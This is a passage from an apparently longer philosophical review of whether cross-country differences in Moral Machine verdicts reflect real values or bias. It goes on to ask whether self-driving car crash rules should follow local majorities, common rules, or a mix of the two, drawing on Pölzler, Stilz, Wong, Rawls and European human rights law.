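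Agreement between countries doesn't prove that a view is right either. Savulescu and colleagues accept that an intuition gains support when people in many cultures share it, but only if nobody has shown it to be biased. They point out that almost everyone once believed women should be subordinate to men. A survey of 130 countries at that time might have found a strong worldwide preference for that view and no clusters of countries.

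Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. If ten witnesses saw a crash from different places, their agreement is good evidence of what happened, but it is much weaker evidence if they all heard about the crash from the same friend. Respondents in nearly all countries favoured women over men in the Moral Machine, and a stereotype of men as expendable could produce that agreement as easily as a good reason could. The Moral Machine did not test preferences about ethnicity or nationality, but smaller studies have found that many people would save a compatriot before a foreigner. That preference would not be impartial even if people worldwide shared it.

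Agreement that people reach by arguing is better evidence for a moral view than agreement they start with. Some universalists, including Huemer, point out that moral views have converged over time, and Michael Smith cites slavery as an issue people once debated intensely. Mackie's followers can answer that ways of life have converged too, which could explain the convergence in moral views. But the debate over slavery at least exposed the view that it was acceptable to objections, and no similar debate preceded the Moral Machine verdicts.

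### Executives and homeless people

Awad and colleagues treat the link between inequality and the preference for sparing executives as a sign that their data reflect something real outside the game. The link could also be a sign of prejudice, if people who see the poor treated badly every day come to value poor people's lives less.

These two readings are compatible, because a prejudice can be a stable feature of a country that a good survey would detect. The correlation is some evidence that the verdicts measure what respondents in each country are inclined to choose, but not that they have good reasons for choosing it.

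In 2018, the Moral Machine team wrote that differences between countries over sex and status seemed to reflect how egalitarian their societies are, which sounds like a difference in values. But in its 2020 reply to Bigman and Gray, the team called the preference for sparing high-status people an implicit bias.

The correlation also can't show which countries are biased. If living with inequality makes people favour executives more, then living with equality makes people favour them less, so the verdicts in Denmark have a social cause just as much as those in Brazil. Anyone who dismisses only the Brazilian verdicts needs a separate argument that equality helps people judge well or that inequality distorts their judgment. They might argue that a person's wealth has no bearing on how much her life matters, but that is a moral argument, and it would be just as strong if there were no correlation.

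The best evidence of bias comes from the sliders. After favouring executives in the dilemmas, visitors most often set the status slider to equal treatment, so their verdicts were wrong by their own stated standard. But the team published the slider results only for the whole world. If visitors in unequal countries also chose equality, the national differences would look like differences in bias. If they set the slider towards executives, they may hold a different value, or a prejudice they are happy to state openly.

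Researchers should also check whether the differences reflect countries' circumstances. Where bereaved families and the unemployed get little public support, people may expect an employer's death to hurt more people. Some respondents may have been thinking of the victims' families and employees rather than the victims' rank. If so, the preference for sparing the executive should weaken when the dilemma says that the executive is retired and that neither person has dependants.

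### Jaywalkers

People are more tolerant of jaywalking where the rule of law is weak, and this is easier to explain without a difference in values. Philosophers often give polygamy as a similar case. One society accepts it and another condemns it, but each may be judging only marriage under its own conditions. People in both could then accept the same basic principle and apply it to different facts.

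For jaywalking, the shared principle might be that people who take a needless risk have a weaker claim to protection. Moral Machine respondents weren't told whether the signal worked, how long the pedestrians had waited, or whether local drivers usually stop on red, so they probably judged the risk from their own experience.

A better dilemma would state that the signal works, that it would have changed within 30 seconds, and that drivers there obey it. If the gap between countries with strong and weak institutions then disappeared, different circumstances would be the best explanation for the original gap. If people in countries with weak institutions were still more lenient, they might care less about obeying the law for its own sake.

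Leniency could also come from self-interest. Someone who crosses on red every day has a reason to think it isn't a serious offence. To test this, researchers could compare people who often jaywalk with people in the same city who rarely do. Both groups know the same streets, so local conditions would be hard to use as an explanation for any difference in their verdicts. Self-interest could also make people harsher, since drivers who never walk anywhere have a reason to blame pedestrians.

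These tests would explain why countries differ, but they wouldn't show whether a jaywalker has a weaker claim to protection. Respondents worldwide favoured pedestrians who crossed legally, and they could all have been too harsh on jaywalkers.

### Children and the elderly

The case for a real difference in values is strongest for age, because people who favor sparing the young and people who favor sparing the old can both give reasons that don't depend on prejudice or factual error. A child usually has more years ahead of her and has had less chance to live. An old person may deserve respect, or gratitude for what she has done for others. Someone can understand both sets of reasons and still give more weight to one.

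The Latin American results suggest that respect for elders doesn't fully explain why countries differ on age. The Moral Machine didn't collect people's reasons for their choices. Some people may have spared a baby because babies are appealing, or an old man out of habitual deference to authority.

Researchers could separate these reasons by changing the facts of the dilemma. Suppose an illness leaves the child only as many years to live as the old person. Respondents who spare children because of the years ahead of them should now be close to indifferent, while those who simply feel more for children should still spare her. In another version, the old person could have abandoned his family and done little for anyone. People who spare the old out of gratitude should change their verdict more than people who think age itself deserves respect.

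Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age. If most people in both countries want this too, respect and years of life may only affect whom they choose when forced to. The conflict in values would still exist but would matter less for policy.

A real conflict over age would not prove relativism. Some universalists accept that certain moral questions have no single right answer, because the values are too different to measure on one scale. If respect for the old and years of life are two such values, two countries could prioritize them differently without either being mistaken. A universalist could accept this and still hold that it is wrong everywhere to run someone over for being poor.

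### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

People in two countries can give the same verdicts for different reasons. In an ordinary trolley case, someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may care little about the number of deaths, object strongly to killing, or just prefer not to get involved. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research that separates these reasons with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction.

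The model needs four versions of each dilemma. In one example, the director of a hospital has a student patient with a contagious virus.

- In two versions, the director can stop the virus with a drug that will kill the student. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.
- In the other two, the student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine to travel home for treatment, which could spread the virus. Again, the virus is either deadly to others or causes only cramps.

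A norm against killing forbids giving the drug, while a norm of saving lives calls for letting the student travel. Each action does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. Here is how often people in two invented countries would act:

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, more good than harm | 37% | 36% |
| Norm forbids acting, more harm than good | 7% | 16% |
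| Norm calls for acting, more good than harm | 72% | 76% |
| Norm calls for acting, more harm than good | 42% | 56% |

Trolley cases usually resemble only the top row, where the two countries look almost the same. The other rows show how they differ:

1. *Consequences (C).* Changing the balance of good and harm changes the first country's answers by 30 points (37 − 7) and the second's by 20 (36 − 16). C is therefore 0.30 in the first country and 0.20 in the second.
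2. *Norms (N).* Changing the norm moves the answers by 35 points in the first country (72 − 37) and 40 in the second (76 − 36). The model applies norms only to the answers that consequences haven't decided, which are 70% and 80% of the total. N is 35/70 = 0.50 in the first country and 40/80 = 0.50 in the second.
3. *Inaction (I).* Neither consequences nor norms decide the remaining 35% of answers in the first country and 40% in the second. In the third row, both considerations favour acting, so everyone who declines does so from a general preference for inaction. That is 28% of people in the first country and 24% in the second, so I is 28/35 = 0.80 and 24/40 = 0.60.

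People in the first country care more about consequences but are also more reluctant to act, and in the top row these differences almost cancel out. Real answers never fit this neatly, so researchers use the values that fit all four rows best. The three numbers describe patterns in people's answers, not what goes on in their minds.

Speckmann and colleagues used the model to compare 392 online workers in the United States and Japan. They expected the Japanese participants to score higher on all three measures, because they thought people in Japan were more likely to define themselves through their relationships with others. Gawronski and Ng report that the Japanese participants did prefer inaction more strongly than the Americans, but were less sensitive to consequences. The two groups did not differ clearly on norms.

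The proposed explanation also failed. The American participants were more likely than the Japanese to see themselves as independent, as expected, but they were also more likely to define themselves through relationships. And people who defined themselves through relationships didn't score clearly higher or lower on any of the three measures.

Qian, Takimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring cultural and gender differences in moral judgment*, collected answers from students in China and online workers in Japan and compared them with existing American data. They got a partly different result:

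| | Speckmann and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | stronger in the United States | no reliable difference |
| Norms | no clear difference | stronger in the United States |
| Preference for inaction | stronger in Japan | stronger in Japan |

Only the difference in inaction appeared in both studies. The Chinese participants resembled the Americans on inaction, so this isn't a general difference between East and West. All the samples were students or online workers, so the researchers would need representative samples to rule out measurement bias. Inaction is also the least stable of the three measures. When Americans took the test twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at only 0.41 for inaction, compared with 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms. Inaction is therefore a poor measure of individuals, though such noise is more likely to hide a difference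 between groups than to create one.

The result doesn't fit easily with the Moral Machine, where the Western cluster, which includes the United States, had the stronger preference for staying on course. The cluster average may not be typical of either country. People may also be reluctant to act themselves, as a hospital director would have to, but not mind whether a car swerves.

The CNI model can show what people in two countries disagree about, but not which of them is biased. Many psychologists call a general preference for inaction the omission bias, because the outcome can be the same whether someone kills a person or lets her die. Gawronski and Ng point out that the same pattern could come from the principle "first, do no harm", which many doctors would call a value. A stronger preference for inaction in Japan could therefore be a moral bias or a real difference in values, depending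 on whether the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters morally. Fraser and Hauser's Mayan example is about this distinction.

### Scoring verdicts by ethical theory

Researchers can also look for the reasons behind verdicts by checking which moral principles they fit. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues did this in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) for 51,122 Moral Machine users who had answered all 13 dilemmas. They turned six principles into simple rules. Three are utilitarian, judging a choice by its results, and three are deontological, judging it by duties or rights.

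| Principle | What the rule favours |
|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | saving the most lives, human or animal |
| Classical utilitarianism | saving the most human lives |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | saving the most years of human life |
| Agent-centred deontology | sacrificing passengers instead of pedestrians |
| Patient-centred deontology | the same, but not swerving if everyone at risk is on foot |
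| Contractarian deontology | saving pedestrians who are crossing legally |

A user's score for a principle is the percentage of her choices that clearly follow it. To count years of life, the researchers assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and elderly people 60, and that everyone lives to 85. One child then has 75 years left, and two elderly people have 50 between them. A user who spares one child over two elderly people therefore follows hedonistic utilitarianism but violates classical utilitarianism. If the choice is between one child and one elderly person, classical utilitarianism doesn't favour either, so the researchers counted the choice as ambiguous for that principle.

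Kuilman and colleagues studied how a machine could combine people's principles by voting, and didn't compare countries. But the same scores, calculated for each country, could help show whether a gap between two countries reflects a recognisable moral disagreement. If respondents in one country more often chose to save the most years of life, and those in another the most people, the gap would look less like noise or prejudice.

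The researchers left out status, sex and fitness because the theories they used don't distinguish between people on those grounds. This is a reason to be wary of the preferences for executives, women and athletes. A preference that no major moral theory supports needs some other justification, and if nobody can supply one, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation.

A good fit with a theory is still weak evidence of someone's reasons. A user who spares children because she finds them appealing gets the same score for hedonistic utilitarianism as one who spares them because they have more years left to live. Kuilman and colleagues also warn that their results depend heavily on which principles they chose and how they simplified them, so poor choices would produce poor results. They left out virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, because it is hard to turn into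 a rule.

None of the six principles gives any weight to respect for elders, which is central to Confucian ethics. A respondent in Taiwan who spares an old woman instead of a girl would get no credit for following a principle and would lose points on hedonistic utilitarianism. If researchers used these scores to screen each country's verdicts for bias, they could mistake a real difference in values for prejudice because the list omits the value.

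## Should a machine's rules follow the country it operates in?

A country has a good claim to set the rules for machines on its own roads, even if the same moral truths hold everywhere. The claim comes from self-government, so it supports decisions by a legitimate public authority and gives the Moral Machine's national averages no special standing. But a local majority has no right to make cars sacrifice people for being poor, foreign or part of a minority.

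Engineers have already proposed designs that vary by country. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) suggests that human experts rate a car's possible paths from 0 to 1, and that developers train one model per country to imitate the ratings. Each model would learn its country's laws, customs and ethics together, so nobody would have to write them out as separate rules. Experts would then decide which moral standards apply in each country, while other proposals would leave that decision to the majority.

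### The relativistic car

Pölzler gives the fullest account of a car that follows the majority. His "relativistic car" is programmed on the assumption that relativism is true, so it does whatever most people where it is driving believe is right. The beliefs of the manufacturer's society don't count, because it is local people whose lives depend on the program. Local habits count only if people also believe those habits are right.

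In Pölzler's example, a boy is crossing on red and an adult is crossing on green. Russia is in the Western cluster and China is in the Eastern one, which has a weaker preference for sparing the young. A relativistic car driving from Russia into China should therefore give less weight to sparing the boy, and more again on the way back. Pölzler explores this idea without endorsing it. He thinks we can't be sure whether morality is relative, and he finds relativism most plausible when it includes some universal limits.

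Giving the boy less weight might not change what the car does. Suppose 60% of people in Russia and 52% in China believe the car should spare him. A car that follows the majority would spare him in both countries. Engineers could instead have the car add up each country's average weights for age, lawfulness and so on, but the total could favour an outcome that most people in that country reject.

### Reasons to follow local beliefs

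Pölzler's first argument is that people will accept self-driving cars more readily if the cars do what those people think is right, which the Moral Machine team also expects. Human error causes most crashes, so faster adoption could save many lives.

But buyers seem to care more about their own safety than about moral agreement. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. Asked how willing they were to buy, on a scale up to 100, participants gave 50 to a car that would protect them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey of British and Japanese consumers, found that making any one setting mandatory cut the number of British people willing to buy by 20%. A rule that matched the national majority would still be mandatory, so it might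 not make people much more willing to buy.

Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the project discourages adoption. The Moral Machine team tested whether seeing such dilemmas puts people off driverless cars and found no evidence that it does.

Another argument for varying the rules by country is that uniform rules would impose the morality of a small part of humanity on the rest, because companies in a few countries, such as the United States, Germany and Japan, will make most self-driving cars. Pölzler expects uniform rules to cause outrage and hostility towards the makers, and to delay the cars' introduction in some places. Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine researchers, has also urged manufacturers to be sensitive to cultural differences.

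This is a good reason not to let manufacturers decide alone, but a common rule doesn't have to come from them. Governments can negotiate one, as they did with the UN's safety rules. A local rule can also impose the majority's morality on everyone else in the country. And a survey can reflect its designers' assumptions even when the respondents live elsewhere. Researchers at an American university chose the Moral Machine's nine attributes, and respondents in other countries could only choose among them.

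Pölzler also argues that a relativistic car would reduce moral uncertainty. Universalists disagree about which moral theory is correct, and their theories may require different actions in a crash. If relativism is true, designers only have to find out what most people in a place believe.

The "if" matters here. Suppose a regulator favours a universal principle that conflicts with the local majority's view, and the car has only two options. She thinks that the principle has an 80% chance of being right if universalism is true. Let *r* be the chance that relativism is true, and ignore the possibility that there are no moral truths. Then:

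- The majority is right with probability *r* + 0.2 × (1 − *r*).
- The principle is right with probability 0.8 × (1 − *r*).

If the probability that relativism is true, *r*, is 0.2, the majority has a 36% chance of being right and the principle has a 64% chance. The majority is more likely to be right only if *r* is above 0.375. A regulator who doubts relativism therefore gains little certainty from a poll, but one who takes it seriously has some reason to follow the majority.

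The relativistic car also replaces moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. Researchers would have to decide whether a gut reaction counts as a belief, and how to tell a moral belief from a personal preference. They would also need representative samples and realistic scenarios, and would have to repeat the surveys as opinions changed. Pölzler acknowledges all these difficulties.

His last argument is that all relativistic cars in one society would follow the same rule, which would prevent conflicts in a pile-up. If some cars swerve to spare the boy and others to spare the adult, both may die. But cars with the same rules everywhere would also avoid this problem, so consistency is an advantage only over letting each owner choose.

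### Self-government without relativism

A people may be entitled to make its own rules even if some of them are wrong, and a universalist can accept this. For example, a parliament might set a speed limit that is too high, but this doesn't give a neighbouring government the right to change it.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer wrote that in a democracy "the people have a right to act wrongly". Anna Stilz defends a similar right for legitimate states. In *Reply to My Critics* (2021), she says that such states sometimes have a right against outside interference even when their decisions fall short of social justice, because their members have an important interest in governing themselves. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), she compares this to hiring in her department. She often disagrees with her colleagues' choices, but she would feel disrespected if the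 dean overruled them, even to appoint the candidate she preferred.

Stilz accepts that a people may not seriously harm others or threaten their essential rights. Other philosophers would limit the right further or reject it:

- Christopher Wellman, in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021), denies that it covers acts that violate anyone's rights. Even if it did, he argues, it would protect a state only when it wronged its own citizens, and not when it wronged outsiders.
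- Øverland and Barry (2011), in *Do Democratic Societies Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, reject the idea that outsiders have a duty not to prevent certain wrongs just because a democracy chose them.

Whether a crash rule should vary by country depends largely on whether it violates someone's rights or is one of several reasonable ways to distribute an unavoidable risk. A rule about how much room to give cyclists seems to be the second kind. A rule that puts executives before homeless people is very hard to defend in that way. A rule that spares the young is harder to classify because people disagree about whether it wrongs the old.

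Even a strong right to self-government would only protect a country from interference, not oblige a foreign company to build whatever the country wanted. A manufacturer could refuse to sell cars that rank people by status without overruling the country's legislature.

### Why a survey average isn't a public decision

Self-government requires more than counting opinions. In Stilz's view, people govern themselves when they value a common political project and accept its way of making decisions, including those they dislike. In her hypothetical example, the United States annexes its occupation zone in Germany after 1945, following a referendum in which Americans and Germans have equal votes and the American majority wins. The vote does not make the annexation legitimate, because the Germans have no shared commitment to being governed with the Americans.

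Visitors to the Moral Machine didn't know that anyone might treat their clicks as votes, and they couldn't debate or repeal any resulting rules. Yet *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which Rahwan and Procaccia worked on, calls 1.3 million of them "voters".

The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* points out that voters in a democracy also owe each other reasons. The Moral Machine did not collect any. Discussion can supply some of these reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate donated kidneys, found that talking to participants brought out parts of their moral reasoning that surveys often miss. It suggests combining such discussions with citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public debate an issue before making recommendations.

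Jaques (2019) argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the survey also asks the wrong question, because each dilemma is about a single crash, while an algorithm is a policy that applies to every crash. Someone might accept hitting a jaywalker to save a person who is crossing legally, and still reject a policy that in effect makes death the penalty for jaywalking. A legislature would have to consider the policy, and could also consider guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines, which the Moral Machine did not offer as options.

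### Reasons for having the same rules everywhere

The main argument for common rules is that everyone's life has equal worth, wherever they are. Jaques illustrates this with a supermarket car park in a world where cars always spare children at the expense of the elderly. Old people would almost certainly be run over there, she writes, and would lose access to public space. This exaggerates the danger, since cars in car parks move slowly and can nearly always brake. But a rule that shifts even a small risk onto old people gives their safety less weight whenever they go out.

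Localists can reply that age is different from race or sex, because most people are young and later old. A rule that favours the young could give everyone similar treatment over a whole life. This reply is reasonable for people who live their whole lives under the rule, but not for those who are already old when it begins. It also doesn't apply to social status.

A second worry is that a majority may want to discriminate. Pölzler imagines a society that believes cars should favour white people over people of colour. A car programmed to follow relativism would have to do so, and by relativism's standards this would be right.

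Pölzler gives several replies. One draws on the philosopher David Wong, who defends a relativism in which human nature and the human condition set some limits on what any society can make right. Perhaps few societies would want strongly racist or sexist cars, and human rights law would sometimes prevent them. Pölzler adds that where most people accept such cars, the discrimination wouldn't slow their adoption. This last reply mainly shows that fast adoption can't be the test of a good rule. Wong's limits are a better answer, but accepting them means accepting that some rules should be the same everywhere.

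### What averaging does to minorities

A rule can disadvantage a minority even when nobody intends it to. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the averaging method that the voting project used. The method represents each person's preferences by the relative weight they give to each attribute, then uses the average of everyone's weights to make decisions.

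Suppose that there are two groups, that everyone within a group agrees, and that dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction. Let φ be the angle between the two groups' arrows, θ the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, and α the minority's share of the population. Then

tan θ = (α × sin φ) / (1 − α + α × cos φ)

and the minority gets its way in θ/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

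| Angle between the groups | Cases they dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. People could also exaggerate their preferences to move the average toward their own view. Feffer and colleagues show that if this exaggeration leads to a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

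One alternative is to pick a random person's preferences for each decision, which would let the minority win 30% of the disputes on average. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests other voting rules that aim to give groups influence in proportion to their size. Localists can also point out that averaging causes the problem, not local rules, since averaging preferences worldwide could override those of whole countries in the same way.

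### Visitors, manipulation and predictability

Local rules also apply to people who had no say in them. A Brazilian tourist crossing a street in Tokyo can't vote in Japan. The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, would give her a vote. Stilz rejects this principle because it would include too many people. Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016, for example, and although the decision mattered to them, it didn't entitle them to a say in its admissions policy. Stilz thinks outsiders' interests should instead limit what a group may decide.

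Localists can answer that tourists already accept foreign traffic laws. But a tourist can adapt to traffic on the left by looking right first when she crosses, whereas she can't do anything about a rule that gives her less protection because of her age or nationality.

Pölzler takes the risk of misuse more seriously than the worry about discrimination. Udo Di Fabio, who led the German Ethics Commission, has suggested that China could program cars to spare people with high scores in its social credit system, which rewards some kinds of civic behaviour. Rich people might also bribe officials or manufacturers to protect their families. Someone could tamper with a universal rule too, but a car that follows local opinion needs regular updates as opinions change, so an illegitimate change would be harder to notice. Governments and companies could also word a poll to get the answer they want, survey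 only certain groups, or invent the data. Published questions, independent audits and a law that changes only after an open vote would reduce this danger.

Predictability is a weaker argument for common rules than it first appears. If rules varied by country, makers would have to test and explain a different version for each one, and travellers wouldn't know how the local cars would treat them. But cars already have to follow different traffic laws. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) also describes a system that the company nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. It ranks rules from sources such as law, ethics and local culture, so a company could presumably change the ranking from one country to another.

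In everyday traffic, adapting to local customs can make a car more predictable. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted cars to follow local conventions about who yields, but one said cars should keep to the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. Unavoidable crashes are so rare that few travellers would plan around the rules for them, whether local or universal.

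### From what people prefer to what a car should do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that it is a logical mistake to derive ethical rules from reports of what people prefer. Dishonesty isn't ethical just because few people are honest. Likewise, a finding that most people in a country would spare an executive doesn't show that a car should.

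They apply this to a project that used Moral Machine data to estimate the preferences of whole regions. If people in a region cared less about an ethnic minority, cars programmed with their preferences would protect that minority less. The Moral Machine's designers avoided this by leaving ethnicity out, but that was itself an ethical choice. They argue that the result is neither an accurate record of the culture nor a sound ethical rule. John Harris attacks the same step in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), calling it a "bizarre premise" that researchers should discover public morality and then program cars to match.

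Relativists can supply the missing premise that whatever most people in a society believe to be right is right in that society. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, accept that such a premise would close the gap, but ask what justifies it. Relativists then have to rely on the argument from moral diversity, which the Moral Machine supports only weakly. Another possible premise is the principle of self-government, that a people ought to make its own rules, but this applies to what the people decide, not to survey results.

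People's opinions can still matter as evidence of how they will behave. In some places, drivers on a main road expect others to push in from side streets and leave room for them, while in other places nobody expects it and pushing in is dangerous. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker point out that a car could follow one principle everywhere, such as choosing the action with the best expected results, and still wait for a gap in some countries but not in others. A survey of drivers would help show which action is safer in each country.

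Crash verdicts are different, because what people think about executives has no effect on what happens when a car hits one. Kim and his co-authors give a similar example, in which a pedestrian runs in front of a car that has another close behind it. Braking might cause a collision, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. They see little point in asking for drivers' opinions, because the physics determines what the car should do.

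Others would use public opinion as one input into moral reasoning. In the method Savulescu and colleagues propose, researchers gather people's intuitions about cases and compare them with a range of moral theories. Where the two conflict, the researchers revise one or the other. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later statement of the method, admits that it isn't clear how to decide which to revise. This gap is serious because that choice could determine whether a country's preference for the young survives. The method does at least require reasons for keeping the preference.

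### Which group should decide?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asks whether AI should follow the moral beliefs of one person, one society or the whole world, and who has the right to decide. Anyone proposing local rules has to answer these questions too.

Setting rules by Moral Machine cluster would be simple. Pölzler notes that cars would need only two settings for age, one for the Eastern cluster and one for everywhere else. But a cluster has no parliament to pass a rule, no court to review it and no voters to change it. Japan and Pakistan are in the same cluster but have no common legislature, and EU rules on cars cover both France and Germany even though they are in different clusters. The clusters also depend on where researchers cut the tree that groups similar countries, so a different cut would move millions of people to another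 group without a vote.

Countries have governments, and *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* cites a finding that grouping Moral Machine respondents by country makes models of their choices more accurate. But being easier to predict doesn't give a group the right to make rules. Most moral disagreement is within countries, which is a problem for relativists, whose view requires each society to have a dominant belief. It is less of a problem for Stilz, who thinks people become a political community by working together through shared institutions and coming to value that cooperation, not by sharing a culture or opinions.

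A country may not even have a majority view. Suppose its people rank three rules for the boy and the adult as follows:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | treat both equally | spare the child | spare the lawful |
| 35% | spare the child | spare the lawful | treat both equally |
| 25% | spare the lawful | treat both equally | spare the child |

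In two-way votes, equal treatment beats sparing the child by 65% to 35%, and sparing the child beats sparing the lawful by 75% to 25%, but sparing the lawful beats equal treatment by 60% to 40%. Whichever rule the country adopts, a majority would prefer another one. A legislature has a procedure for reaching a decision anyway, but a car designed to follow the country's majority belief would have none to follow.

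Regional rules might fit residents' beliefs more closely than national ones. Pölzler mentions Bavaria and South Carolina as possible cultures of their own, though cars might then need hundreds or even thousands of settings. Stilz supports more autonomy for minorities that feel persistently alienated from a larger state, in places such as Scotland, Catalonia and Quebec. The case for regional crash rules is strongest where a region already makes its own traffic laws, as American states do.

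Rules could also vary by individual rather than by country. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) reviews proposals for an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose how their car resolves dilemmas. This might be popular. In the British data from *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, more people would buy a driverless car if they could choose among three algorithms than if everyone had to have the same one.

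But selfish choices could leave everyone worse off. Suppose a million people spend equal time driving and walking, and each year 300 unavoidable crashes force a car to kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians.

- If every car minimizes deaths, 300 passengers die each year, and each person's risk is 3 in 10,000.
- If one person switches to a selfish setting, her own risk falls to almost zero.
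- If everyone does the same, 600 pedestrians die each year, and each person's risk doubles to 6 in 10,000.

Each person has a reason to switch no matter what the others do, so free choice leads to the worse result. Savulescu and colleagues add that people would probably program their cars to save their own families or people like themselves. An ethical knob would also let a car's owner decide how much to protect strangers on the pavement, who would have no say.

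## Can common rules be combined with local choices?

Countries can agree on a minimum set of common rules and make their own choices within it. European Union law already does this for self-driving cars. It bans weighing people by personal characteristics in all member countries, while traffic rules differ from country to country. Most schemes of this kind would forbid cars to favour people of higher status. The schemes differ more on age, where differences between countries in Moral Machine verdicts are most likely to reflect a real difference in values.

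### Wong's limits on relativism

In David Wong's pluralistic relativism, several moralities can be true, but not all of them. Wong (2023) calls this a "bounded plurality" in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*. In his view, morality helps people cooperate without relying on force and helps each person balance conflicting motives, such as self-interest and concern for others. In an interview with Marshall in *The Pluralist*, he compares moralities to bridges. Engineers can build a good bridge in more than one way, but its purpose and the available materials rule out many designs.

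Wong argues that every adequate morality must include certain things:

- *Reciprocity.* People should return good for good. Otherwise, cooperation would demand too much of anyone with normal self-interest.
- *Justifiability to the governed.* Nobody may defend putting one group below another with falsehoods, such as the claim that some races are naturally inferior.
- *Accommodation.* People should try to stay on constructive terms with those they seriously disagree with.

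Within these limits, societies can give different priorities to the same values. Wong, in *Making An Effort To Understand*, cites a 1992 study in which American and Indian respondents judged whether someone should steal a train ticket if there was no other way to get to a best friend's wedding. All the Americans thought it was wrong, while most of the Indians thought it was morally required. But when someone's life was at risk, both groups tended to put justice before personal obligations. This single study covered only two countries and didn't involve cars, but it suggests that moral priorities may differ less when lives are at stake.

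Wong's limits would exclude a car that favours white people, at least if the case for it rests on falsehoods about race. They less clearly exclude a car that favours executives, because someone who believes that high rank deserves deference hasn't necessarily made a factual mistake. A critic could instead appeal to reciprocity, since a homeless person who obeys the traffic lights helps keep others safe but would get less protection in return.

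A review of Wong's 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people within a society also disagree. A few Confucian families in the United States might accept all the universal limits but reject the priorities of most Americans, and it isn't clear why being outnumbered would make them wrong. The reviewer expects Wong to answer that these families also belong to the Confucian tradition and are right by its standards. That answer may work for family life, but a self-driving car can't follow two conflicting traditions at the same crossing.

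Countries can adopt a mixed scheme without agreeing on whether relativism is true, since universalists can accept local variety too. But Pölzler cites studies in which universalists tended to be less tolerant of people who disagreed with them.

### A margin of discretion

The European Court of Human Rights, which covers 46 countries, lets governments decide some moral questions for themselves, a discretion it calls the "margin of appreciation". In 1976 the Court accepted Britain's conviction of a publisher over a schoolbook with a section on sex, although the book had appeared in several other European countries. The judges reasoned that Europe had no uniform view of morals, and that national authorities were better placed than an international court to judge what their societies needed.

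The Court allows countries less discretion when a law affects something central to a person's life, or when most European countries agree on the issue. In 1981 it ruled against Northern Ireland's criminal ban on sex between men, even though it accepted that many people there strongly supported the ban.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies, forbids discrimination on grounds including sex, race, social origin and property. A government would therefore struggle to defend cars programmed to spare executives over homeless people. The Convention doesn't list age, but the Court treats it as covered by "other status". In 2010 the Court let Switzerland refuse a single woman in her late forties permission to adopt a second child, partly because European countries had no common position on such adoptions. A crash rule based on age would be harder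 to defend because it concerns the right to life, and the Court doesn't appear to have ruled on one.

This kind of scheme works best with a court that can overrule governments, and no human rights court has that power over the United States, China or Japan. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is open to countries outside Europe, and the United States and Japan have signed it. It has no court of its own. The convention requires governments to protect human rights when AI is used, but gives them some choice in how they deal with private companies, which would include carmakers.

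### Reasons that everyone could accept

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that people in a free society would always disagree about religion and morality. He argued that its basic laws should therefore rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, which he called public reason. People with different outlooks can also support the same principles for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus.

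A rule that cars must give cyclists plenty of room might meet this standard. Some people would support it because cyclists are easily hurt, others because the car creates most of the danger, and others because their religion tells them to protect the vulnerable. By contrast, people who reject the aim of maximizing total well-being would have no reason to accept a crash rule based only on that aim.

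Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus requires more than a large majority in a survey. Moral Machine respondents usually spared the young, but Rawls's test is whether those who would lose from a rule favoring the young, including old people, could reasonably accept the case for it. A bargain between rival groups isn't enough either, because each group might abandon it after gaining enough power to get its own way.

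The more people already agree on, the more precise the rules can be. If they share detailed views, for example about the difference between killing someone and letting someone die, lawmakers could use those views to write detailed crash rules. If they agree on very little, lawmakers could hold self-driving cars to roughly the same standards as human drivers, or not allow them. Using human standards is hard because the law expects drivers to anticipate danger, and engineers would have to turn that expectation into instructions for a machine.

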